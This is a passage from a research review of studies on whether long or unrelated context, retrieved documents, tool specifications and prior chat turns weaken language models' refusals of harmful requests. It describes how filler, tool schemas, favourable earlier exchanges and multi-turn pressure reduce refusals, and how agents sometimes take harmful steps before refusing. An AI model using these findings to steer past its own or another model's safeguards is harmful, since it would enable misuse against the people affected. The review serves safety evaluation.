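The choice of requests matters as well. On 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, gpt-oss-20b scored 98% without background text, 88% at 16,000 tokens and 92% at 64,000. For gpt-oss-120b, the scores were 97%, 95% and 91%. AdvBench requests are blunt and have been public for years, so models may have learned to refuse them especially firmly. Background text may more easily stop models from refusing requests nearer the border between acceptable and harmful.

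Safety also varied by type of harm within AdvBench, averaging 98.1% for requests about illegal activities but 91.1% for misinformation across all models and all three lengths. Almost every answer was safe without the book, so the misinformation score must have averaged about 87% in the two conditions that included the book. Only nine of the 100 requests were about misinformation, though, so a few unusual requests could explain the difference.

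The design also doesn't separate the prompt's length from the request's distance from the end. A request at a random point in 64,000 tokens has, on average, 32,000 tokens after it, and that distance could matter. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found that models generally detected harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning of a text, and detected fewer as the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, though they measured detection rather than refusal. As Chen and colleagues point out, harmless filler also dilutes the request as it lengthens the prompt, so a decline could come from either change.

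### Safe answers that miss the request

In Fu and colleagues' control, a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for an answer that fulfilled the harmful request, counted as unsafe. The safety score is 100% minus the share of answers rated 5, so a score of 99% can include answers that overlooked the request and summarised the book, as well as refusals.

Fu and colleagues inserted harmless requests into the same kind of background text and measured how often gpt-oss-20b handled them correctly. The results give some idea of how often a model might miss a request. The success rate was 95% with no background text, 90% at 16,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. These figures are all multiples of five, so the sample may have been small.

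At 64,000 tokens, the model failed on a quarter of the harmless requests. If it missed harmful requests equally often, it fulfilled one of the roughly 75 it didn't miss, so its harmful compliance rate was about 1.3% rather than 1%. The correction is tiny because the model almost never fulfilled a harmful request. If all 15 models had missed a quarter of the requests, their average harmful compliance at this length would rise from about 5% to 7%. Lost ability might therefore hide a modest part of the effect, but correcting for it wouldn't show a collapse of safety in most of these models.

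Partial help is harder to correct for. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the user's intent gets a 4, which counts as safe. A model could therefore give more of these partial answers under long filler with no change in its score. The judging was otherwise sound. The judge received only the original request and the answer, so the length of the book couldn't directly affect its ratings. In a comparison of three judges, each pair gave identical ratings on more than 96% of the answers.

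The sampling settings could also hide a change. Fu and colleagues ran the nine closed models, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at a temperature of zero, a shortcut that Miller advises against.

The gap between these high scores and the low ones in Lu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't show that developers have fixed the problem since 2024, because the two studies used different requests, documents and scoring rules. Training does make a difference, though. In the other paper titled *LongSafety*, Huang and colleagues found that mixing short safety examples with ordinary training on long texts did not make models safe on long inputs, but adding their own long safety examples improved results. Their tests included both harmful documents and harmful requests among harmless documents, so the results don't show how much of the improvement applied to filler.

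### Retrieved documents

Many companies connect a language model to a collection of documents. When a user asks a question, software searches the collection for matching passages and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The search doesn't always find what the user wants, so the model may receive a request surrounded by loosely related or unrelated text.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), even a small amount of on-topic text can make a model give more unsafe answers. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions alone and 9.2% with the paragraphs. When the judges found nothing harmful in any of the five paragraphs, the rate was still 7.9%. With safe paragraphs,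 GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Length probably doesn't explain a jump that takes only five paragraphs. An and colleagues found that unsafe answers became more common as they added documents, but those documents were also on topic. They read a sample of the unsafe answers given when the documents were safe. Sometimes the models used harmless information in harmful ways, and sometimes they didn't follow the instruction to rely on the documents and answered from their own knowledge. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise relevant sources leads a model to treat the subject as acceptable, and that its safety training may not have covered this situation.

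Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested harmful questions with random documents, a condition An and colleagues did not try. They asked five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Each model received every question with no documents, with an article that contained the answer, with on-topic articles that did not, and with random articles on harmless subjects such as birds or botanical gardens. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the correct harmful answer in three of these conditions.

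| Model | No documents | On-topic documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Adding random documents made every model much less likely to give the harmful answer. A majority vote of three safety classifiers also rated this condition the safest overall. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that long context alone does not cause unsafe behaviour in these models. Their results would be strong evidence against the token-count hypothesis if the added text had been the only change, but it was not.

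But the instructions changed too. The model was instructed to answer from its own knowledge when the prompt had no documents, and only from the documents when the prompt included them. A model that follows the second instruction can't answer a question about explosives from an article on botanical gardens, even if it would otherwise answer.

An and colleagues' results on harmless questions suggest how strong this effect can be. Under a similar instruction, Llama 3 8B answered 65.2% of harmless questions correctly with matching paragraphs and 0.3% with random ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 77.8% and 1.9%. Since random paragraphs nearly eliminated correct answers to harmless questions, a similar drop in harmful answers doesn't show that the models judge harm better. Even with matching paragraphs, Gemma 7B refused 22.2% of the harmless questions, often because it wrongly concluded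 that the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. An and colleagues attribute its apparent safety to this weakness.

The reasons for refusing also changed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a judge model to sort refusals into those based on safety and those based on missing information. Refusals based on missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. In one example, Phi-4 was asked about a way to cause deaths and, without documents, declined because the subject was dangerous. With gardening articles, it replied only that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies count as refusals, but the second doesn't suggest that the model would refuse if the documents contained the answer. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied an article containing the answer, the five models gave that answer for between 41% and 91% of the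 harmful questions.

The amount of text was small and uneven. Each prompt included at most three articles, each cut off at about 12,000 characters, so even the longest contexts were under 10,000 tokens. In one example from the benchmark, the on-topic articles total 33,864 characters and the random ones total 8,261, with one random article only 32 characters long. These results can't show what happens with 100,000 tokens of filler.

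The comparison between on-topic and random documents is more trustworthy because the instruction was the same for both. All five models gave more harmful answers with the on-topic articles. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the safety classifiers also found more harmful answers with these articles than with no documents. In one case, Qwen wrote that the on-topic articles lacked the information, then supplied it anyway. With random articles, it also wrote that the information was missing but didn't supply it. If the on-topic articles were usually longer, as in the published example, length could explain the difference. Lu and colleagues' experiment better addresses this objection because its on-topic and unrelated texts were equally long.

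Studies of deliberate attacks have also tested harmless filler. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that harmless or even meaningless text could weaken the safety of older open models, mostly when it came with an instruction designed to make them misbehave. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, attributed weakened safety to context length itself, but in their tests unrelated text had much less effect than on-topic text.

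## Filler in tasks given to agents

An agent can act on a harmful request, for example by sending messages or posting online, where a chatbot would only produce text. By the time it acts, it often has a long history in its context. Hadeliya and colleagues most directly tested whether filler changes how often agents refuse. Of their four models, GPT-4.1-nano refused much more often under long filler, Grok 4 Fast refused much less often, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 changed little. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became far worse at harmless tasks, which makes their refusal rates hard to interpret.

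### The AgentHarm benchmark

The tasks came from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks for agents in 11 categories, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime. One task is to find a forger online and order a fake passport. The agent has to call several tools in a sensible order and use what one tool returns in its next call. The tools are simulated, so the search tool returns pages prepared for the benchmark and the email tool sends nothing. Each task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The counterpart to the passport task is to email a consulate about a lost passport.

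AgentHarm has two main scores, a harm score and a refusal rate. The harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, using a checklist for each task. The checklist might cover whether the agent called every necessary tool and wrote to the right address. Ordinary code checks most items, and a judge model handles only narrow questions, such as whether an email is on topic. For the refusal rate, a judge model reads all the agent's messages and decides whether the agent refused.

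An agent that doesn't refuse can still fail at the task, so the two scores are related roughly as follows:

harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × score on the tasks it does not refuse

GPT-4o, for example, refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest. Its harm score would be 46.0% if refused tasks scored zero, but it was 48.4% because an agent gets partial credit for any steps it completes before it refuses.

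The models in these tests refused less often as agents than as chatbots, even without filler. When Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote similar requests that needed only a text answer, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50.0% to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88.6% to 95.5%.

Each task comes in four versions, with or without detailed instructions and with or without a hint about which tool to call first. Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest version, which has both, so that they would not mistake the difficulty of a task for an effect of filler. This version also had the lowest refusal rate, which left room for refusals to rise, and using one version kept costs down. The results therefore come from only 44 tasks, each run at least three times, and agents might fail sooner on tasks that require more planning.

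### Four kinds of filler

Hadeliya and colleagues added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task. The filler was random tokens, fiction, on-topic articles or descriptions of other AgentHarm tasks.

Some of the other tasks used as filler are harmful, so an agent that refuses might be responding to one of them. The prompt also told the agent to complete only the main task and ignore the rest, which is another change unrelated to length. Results with this filler are therefore weak evidence for or against the token-count hypothesis.

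The main refusal results come from prompts with random tokens placed after the task, which mixes the effect of a longer prompt with the effect of a greater distance between the task and the model's response. This placement is also unusual for a working agent, whose history mostly comes before the latest request.

### Refusals and ability under random tokens

The table shows how each model's refusals of harmful tasks and its score on harmless tasks changed as the random filler grew.

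| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly 10% to 20%, with a jump near the limit of its window | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest length tested |

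Hadeliya and colleagues give conflicting figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of filler. They put it at about 10% in the abstract, but in the results they write that the rate became "half as high", which would make it about 40%. The rate falls in both accounts, by either 70 points or 40.

Chance probably doesn't explain the fall from 80% to 40% or GPT-4.1-nano's 35-point rise. With 44 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points for the fall, even without counting the added precision from using the same tasks at every length. It is about 16 points for the rise. DeepSeek-V3.1's changes between 10% and 20% are too small to interpret.

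Only Grok 4 Fast behaved as the token-count hypothesis predicts. GPT-5's result counts especially against the hypothesis, because its refusal rate was very high and had plenty of room to fall. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose instead of falling, though they were lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000.

GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have had nothing to do with harm. The standard instructions for AgentHarm's refusal judge exclude replies that cite missing information or a technical problem, but they count a very short apology as a refusal even without a reason. An agent that apologised because its prompt ended in gibberish could therefore get the same label as one that refused because it recognised a crime. Eliav also found more refusals in long prompts where the questions were harmless.

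The kind of filler mattered for GPT-4.1-nano too. With fillers of equal length, it completed harmful tasks most often when the filler was fiction, followed by on-topic articles, random tokens and other tasks. These results are harm scores, so the differences may reflect ability as well as refusal. The order also differs from the results with documents, where on-topic text made models less safe than unrelated text. One possible reason is that a Wikipedia article on propaganda, the filler for the disinformation tasks, does not help an agent call tools. Grok 4 Fast showed no consistent order, and its scores with all four fillers converged beyond 50,000 tokens.

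For both models, the harm score fell more slowly when the filler came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues report this comparison for harm scores but not for refusals, so the large changes in refusals may depend on the less natural position.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

If the reported figures are right, Grok 4 Fast's refusals of harmful tasks fell from 80% to 10% as the filler grew longer. But at the length where refusals reached 10%, it scored zero on the harmless tasks, which require the same skills. An agent that can't email a consulate is unlikely to succeed in ordering a forged passport, and Grok 4 Fast's harm score fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

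Shorter lengths are more worrying in principle, because a model may refuse less while it can still do the task. Grok 4 Fast's refusals began to decline after 5,000 tokens, well before its ability collapsed, but between those points its harm score stayed close to its level without filler. DeepSeek-V3.1's harm score did rise at lengths up to 50,000 tokens, while its refusals fell slightly. This change was small, but it matters more for safety than Grok 4 Fast's much larger one, because DeepSeek-V3.1 could still do the work.

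With long filler, GPT-4.1-nano did less harm both because it refused more often and because it became less capable. Without filler, it attempted about 95% of the harmful tasks and scored 80% on harmless ones. Multiplying these figures suggests a harm score of about 76%. With 200,000 tokens of filler, it attempted 60% and scored 40%, which gives 24%. Hadeliya and colleagues found a threefold fall in its harm score, which fits this estimate well. Much of the fall came from lost ability, so the refusal rate alone would give a misleading picture of how much safer the model became.

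The harm score also measures only the harm the user asked for. With real tools, a confused agent could email the wrong person or delete the wrong file, and AgentHarm would record this as a failed task.

### Refusals after the agent has begun to act

An agent may already have acted by the time it refuses, whereas a chatbot that refuses has usually revealed nothing. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal immediate if the agent declines right after reading the task, and delayed if it has already called at least one tool. An agent given the phone request might search the partner's messages for personal details before refusing, which already invades the partner's privacy. The refusal rate still counts this the same as an immediate refusal.

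Hadeliya and colleagues think delayed refusals may occur because the early steps of a harmful task often look harmless. For example, a web search has many uses, but a false social media post is more obviously harmful. Delayed refusals were a small percentage of all refusals, but their share grew as the context got longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that long contexts make an agent less able to recognise a threat at the start, so it has to depend on safeguards that act later.

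The share of refusals that are delayed can grow even if the number of delayed refusals doesn't. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 harmful tasks, 76 immediately and 4 after a delay. With filler, it refuses 36 immediately and still 4 after a delay. The delayed share doubles from 5% to 10% because there are fewer immediate refusals.

Some agents also resist a task without refusing it. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw GPT-4o make a first tool call and then write a respectful message when the task called for an insulting one. A judge that looks for refusals could easily miss this, but the harm score would reflect it.

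### Weaknesses of the experiment

Hadeliya and colleagues tested only four models, too few to show how common either change is, and could not afford to include any Claude model. They reached most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. The companies that handle these requests may apply their own safety filters, so some refusals could have come from a filter rather than the model. It is unclear which service they used for GPT-5, because they list OpenRouter in one place and OpenAI's own service in another.

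GPT-5 also had a different judge from the other three models, so comparisons between GPT-5 and the others are weak. Comparing one model with itself at different filler lengths is safer because the judge stays the same. This still assumes that the judge scores the agent's stranger replies under long filler as accurately as its replies under short filler.

Token counts also make it harder to compare models. Hadeliya and colleagues recounted the random text with DeepSeek-V3.1's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, but not with Grok 4 Fast's. Grok 4 Fast's "200,000 tokens" might therefore be a different number if counted with its own tokenizer. This could shift the token count at which its behaviour changed, but it wouldn't explain the change. The count for DeepSeek-V3.1 is also puzzling, because they report a result at 200,000 tokens for a model whose window they give as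 128,000.

They also describe differences between categories of harm, such as an earlier rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals for fraud. Each of the eight categories has only five or six of the 44 tasks, so these patterns may be due to chance.

### Tool specifications and the refusal direction

An agent's prompt is longer than a short chat and also includes a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and a specification of each tool. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated which of these parts weakens refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent.

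To locate the cause, they measured a signal inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The result is called the refusal direction, because earlier work found that pushing a model's internal numbers along it can cause refusals and pushing against it can suppress them. A new request then gets a refusal score:

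s = h · r ÷ ‖r‖

Here h is the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, r is the refusal direction, and ‖r‖ is its length. A high score means the model represents the request much as it represents harmful ones.

Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. They derived the refusal direction from 70% of the pairs, presented as ordinary chat, and tested it on the rest. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They then added the parts of an agent's prompt one after another.

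| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat with harmless text of equal length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The last row shows a filler test, in which Pan and colleagues lengthened the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions until it was about as long as the full agent prompt. The filler lowered the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.034, while the full agent prompt lowered it by 0.106 to 0.187. Length alone could therefore account for about 6% of the full agent prompt's drop in Llama, 16% in Mistral and 30% in Qwen. The test had only 120 pairs, so a drop as small as the one filler caused in Llama could be noise.

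The format of the tool specifications mattered more than their meaning. Developers usually write them as a schema, which uses nested labels and brackets that software can read. When Pan and colleagues converted the schemas into plain text with the same information, the AUROC recovered to between 0.845 and 0.898. It improved little when they kept the schema but replaced its words with pronounceable nonsense. They suggest that training on tool use may teach models to associate the schema format with taking action.

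They also tested the cause directly in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring how the schema format shifts the model's activations, then subtracting that shift while the agent worked. Refusals rose from 5.0% to 47.5%, and valid harmful tool calls fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. Subtracting twice the shift reduced harmful calls to 2.5%, but refusals fell back to 20.0% and the other 77.5% of outputs were malformed, so here too the drop in harmful calls came partly from lost ability.

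The format effect also appeared on AgentHarm, where Pan and colleagues had each model check the request before acting. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.2% of harmful tasks when the check included schemas and 72.2% when it used plain text. The difference was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which refused 70.5% with schemas and 79.5% with plain text. GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer harmful tasks with plain text (57.4%) than with schemas (66.4%). But its overall accuracy implies that it mishandled about 43% of harmless tasks with schemas, compared with 13% with plain text, so plain text still helped it tell harmful tasks from harmless ones.

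These results explain why comparing a long agent session with a short chat would exaggerate the effect of length. They don't explain what Hadeliya and colleagues found, because their agents had the same tool specifications with and without filler. If tool specifications suppress refusals, filler that dilutes them could bring some refusals back, which might be why GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose, but neither experiment tested this. Pan and colleagues also didn't measure refusals in their length-matched chat, and an ordinary agent prompt is far shorter than 200,000 tokens.

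A model that refuses less often may still recognize the harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on AgentHarm tasks presented in several forms. An agent-style system prompt without tools made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models when tools were visible, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in prose. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the tasks in chat, between 39.5% and 55.1% with tools visible, and 9.6% when told to act.

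Even so, Rodríguez and colleagues could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests by reading the models' internal numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a direction derived from chat gave an AUROC of 0.947 on chat prompts and 0.809 on prompts with tools. Pan and colleagues found a similar drop, but Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise how much of the signal remains. Among requests that looked equally harmful internally, the models refused less often when tools were present. They conclude that tools mainly raise the level of harm at which a model refuses. However, they did not match the prompts for length, and they scored chat with a judge model but tool use by checking for tool calls, so either difference could explain part of the gap.

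*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar gap in five models. When given tools, each model took a forbidden action on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat. A weaker signal along the refusal direction predicted these unsafe actions fairly well (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). Strengthening the signal nearly eliminated them, but only at levels that also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled the output, so the refusal direction is only part of the explanation.

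### Evidence from newer agents

No published study appears to have repeated Hadeliya and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. Repeating it would be valuable because the collapse in ability that limited harm in 2025 may no longer happen at the same context lengths. The coding agents in the TraceLab logs routinely worked with long histories, with a median of about 120,000 tokens.

The closest design uses formatting rules instead of harmful requests. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave agents eight rules, such as never using bullet points, and had them investigate a software fault. Some agents also received 20 extra tool specifications, about 10,000 tokens in all. Gamage also tested two models with extra specifications that were similar in structure and somewhat longer, but described only neutral monitoring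 tools.

With the extra specifications, the share of trials in which the model broke at least one rule was 12.7 percentage points higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points higher for Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage attributes 38% of Gemini's increase and none of Llama's to the volume of text, but these shares are very uncertain. With 180 trials per condition, the margin of error is about 10 points for Gemini and 9 for Llama, so Llama's increase could be chance. The rules also came from a document in the prompt, while refusal comes largely from training, so rule-following and refusal may not weaken in the same way.

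Longer sessions produced more harm in *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test in which a simulated user pressures an agent over many turns. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe completions rose from 5% with one turn to 22% over the full session, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 12% to 41%. When the simulated user could not see the agent's replies and adapt to them, GPT-4o's rate over the full session was 11%. Adaptive pressure therefore accounts for a large part of GPT-4o's rise. The rest cannot be attributed to length alone, because the simulated user still made repeated attempts to obtain something harmful.

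*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that read images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each harmful request came with a picture, and the models answered either directly or after using tools to zoom in, read text, label objects or run code. Every model refused less often with tools on all three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

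Takehi and colleagues propose dilution as one cause because failures became more common with each additional tool call. They looked only at requests that the same model had refused without tools, which removes some differences in difficulty. But a model that is already going to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools, while one that is going to help may call several. The extra calls could therefore result from the model's being on course to help.

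Takehi and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. When they repeated the original request and picture just before the final answer, every model refused more often, and failures fell by 7.6% on average. This fits dilution, but it also fits an effect of distance, since the repeated request was close to the answer. Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with dilution. They replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that always returned the original picture, so each call put part of the request back into the context, yet the failure rate stayed at about 34%.

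## Unrelated conversation before a sensitive request

A chatbot's history is mostly conversation, whereas an agent's is mostly files and tool output. Suppose the person who wants to get into a partner's phone spends an afternoon asking the chatbot about storm drains instead of pasting in the drainage report, gets a helpful reply each time, and then asks about the phone. The chat could be as long as the report, at 133,000 tokens, and just as unrelated to the request.

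No published experiment appears to have measured how often models refuse harmful requests after unrelated, harmless chats of different lengths. In several similar experiments, the subject of the chat and the model's own earlier replies often changed the outcome, but there is little sign that length alone did.

### How a chat differs from a document

The user supplies all of a pasted document, but the model writes about half the messages in a chat. In the chat about drains, all of the model's messages are helpful answers, so the chat already contains a long record of compliance before the question about the phone.

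An unrelated conversation also puts more text between the system prompt and the sensitive request. A document of the same length does too, but older research suggests that models may be affected by conversational turns as well as by distance. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each round, the researchers swapped in a test question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt as the rounds went on and began to adopt the other chatbot's.

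They then measured how much attention a smaller Llama 2 model paid to the system prompt as the conversation grew. If a model spread its attention evenly, the share on a system prompt of s tokens would be

π(t) = s ÷ t

where t is the number of tokens so far. A 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 2,000, whoever wrote the text. The measured share behaved differently. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The model's own words therefore seemed to cost the system prompt little attention, while the other speaker's words cost it a lot. By that logic, a document written entirely by someone else could draw away at least as much attention as a chat of equal length.

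The evidence for that claim is limited to one attention head in 12 conversations, with a model whose context window held 4,096 tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues say only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it faded together. When they increased attention to the system prompt, the model followed it better, which supports a causal link, although its score on a general knowledge test fell. The system prompt's influence may also fade without weakening refusal, as with Gamage's formatting rules.

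### Short chats before a borderline request

The experiment closest to the drain chat used a very short conversation. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put real questions from a public computer security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For one test they chose 20 ambiguous questions, which could come from either a security professional or an intruder. Before each question they placed two invented exchanges. In one version the assistant had twice refused the same question, in another it had twice answered it, and in the third it had helped with an unrelated password reset. They matched the versions for length. The table shows the outcomes of the 160 trials in each version.

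| Earlier exchanges | Full help | Limited help | Refusal | Blocked by provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of the same question | 67 | 75 | 17 | 1 |
| Help with a password reset | 108 | 41 | 9 | 2 |
| Help with the same question | 123 | 30 | 4 | 3 |

With length held about equal, the share of questions that got full help ranged from 42% to 77%, depending on what the assistant appeared to have said earlier. This is strong evidence that the content of a chat affects how often models help. It doesn't show whether the password chat made the models more or less likely to help than no chat, because Yang and colleagues give no separate figure for these 20 questions asked alone.

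Their larger test of 50 ambiguous questions allows a rough estimate. In that test, the models fully helped 57.8% of the time after refusals, 75.3% with no history and 81.0% after acceptances, so the rate with no history was about three quarters of the way from the lowest rate to the highest. If the same held for the 20 questions, the models would have fully helped with about 68% of them when asked alone. The rate after the password chat was 67.5%, so that harmless chat may have had almost no effect.

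Earlier acceptances had an uncertain effect on compliance. In the larger test, two earlier acceptances raised the rate of full help by 5.75 points compared with no history. But when the researchers repeated the comparison with five models, 20 questions and three answers each, the rate was slightly lower after acceptances (90.0%) than with no history (93.0%). Earlier refusals clearly lowered the rate in both tests. A series of helpful answers about an unrelated topic, such as drains, contains no refusals, so it would lack the factor with the most reliable effect.

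The test has limits as a guide to long chats. The assistant's two replies about the password totaled only 418 words, perhaps 560 tokens. A password reset is also more closely related to computer security than storm drains are. Most of the answers that were not fully helpful gave limited help and were not refusals.

One harmless exchange before a sensitive request can also make models much less likely to comply. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 60 requests for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. In one condition, the model first answered a neutral question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer. This lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Compliance fell from 58.8% to 41.0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from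 29.8% to 0.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

A single question and its answer add little text, so length is an unlikely cause. A plain factual answer may instead lead the model to stay factual and avoid giving an opinion. These requests were also far from dangerous, and the models mostly declined them by saying they couldn't know the answer. The same study also tested an earlier request that was on an unrelated subject but that the model was meant to refuse. After that request, compliance rose in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 and fell clearly in five other models. The paper acknowledges that it lacked a control with an unrelated, harmless first turn.

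Compliance also fell in longer on-topic chats in another of Yang and colleagues' tests. They led the models through an explanation of a security task, a feasibility assessment and a limited demonstration, then asked for another version. The models helped fully 57.2% of the time, down from 74.2% when they received only the original question. For clearly harmless questions, full help fell from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200, so the models became more cautious in general. However, the last message also differed, so the effect of the earlier turns is unclear. Two of the eight models became more willing to help.

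For plainly harmful requests, the only evidence is a measurement of a model's internal activations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a safety method that switches on when a model's activations resemble those that lead to refusal. It switched on for 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and for 89.5% when a harmless, on-topic question and answer came first. This small drop suggests that one exchange barely changes how the model represents the request, but it is weak evidence about the effect of fifty exchanges.

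### Replacing the model's earlier answers

A long chat is useful only if an experimenter can separate the effect of the model's answers from the effect of their length. Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) found a way to do this for ordinary tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Five models worked on six kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and database queries, while the user revealed the requirements over several messages. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

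Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100. The shorter history could have caused this, so the researchers also tested a subset of 264 conversations with the neutral word repeated until it was as long as the original answer. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 points with the long one. The 95% interval for the difference was −3.9 to 3.5 points, so length had at most a small effect here, while removing the model's own words had a measurable one.

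Results varied widely around the averages. Scores rose 22.3 points on tasks that required the model to call software functions. They fell 13.3 points on coding tasks, perhaps because the deleted answers contained code the model still needed. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier answers. In another test, the researchers replaced one answer at a time in conversations that had gone badly. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 10.8% made it worse and the rest changed nothing. The replaced answer's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

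These results concern task success, and a model could respond differently when deciding whether to refuse. The deleted answers were also about the task, unlike a chat about drains. The length control was imperfect because it matched words rather than tokens, and a long string of one repeated word is itself strange text. The method would still work well for studying refusals. An experimenter could replace the helpful answers about drains with neutral text of equal length and see whether the response to the phone question changes.

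### Some subjects change the model's behaviour

Unrelated chats may also differ from one another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model drifts from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They recorded the activations of three open models as each played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average across roles from the activations of the model's default character. This gave them a direction inside the model, much like the refusal direction, along which they could track the model's position during a conversation.

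They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their default character in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The number of turns was similar in all four areas, so the difference came from the subject.

The researchers had the models play a role and answer an innocuous question, then asked one of 440 harmful questions unrelated to the first. The further the first answer drifted from the model's default character, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models that had stayed near their default character rarely gave harmful answers. Some of the correlation probably comes from the roles themselves, since playing a demon led to more harmful answers than playing an angel at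 a similar distance.

*The Assistant Axis* found that the model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation. If that holds after a change of subject, a practical chat about drains should have little effect once the person asks about the phone. An equally long conversation about the person's grief might have more. But the paper doesn't test either case, and in a natural conversation the latest message largely continues the earlier subject.

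### Longer conversations

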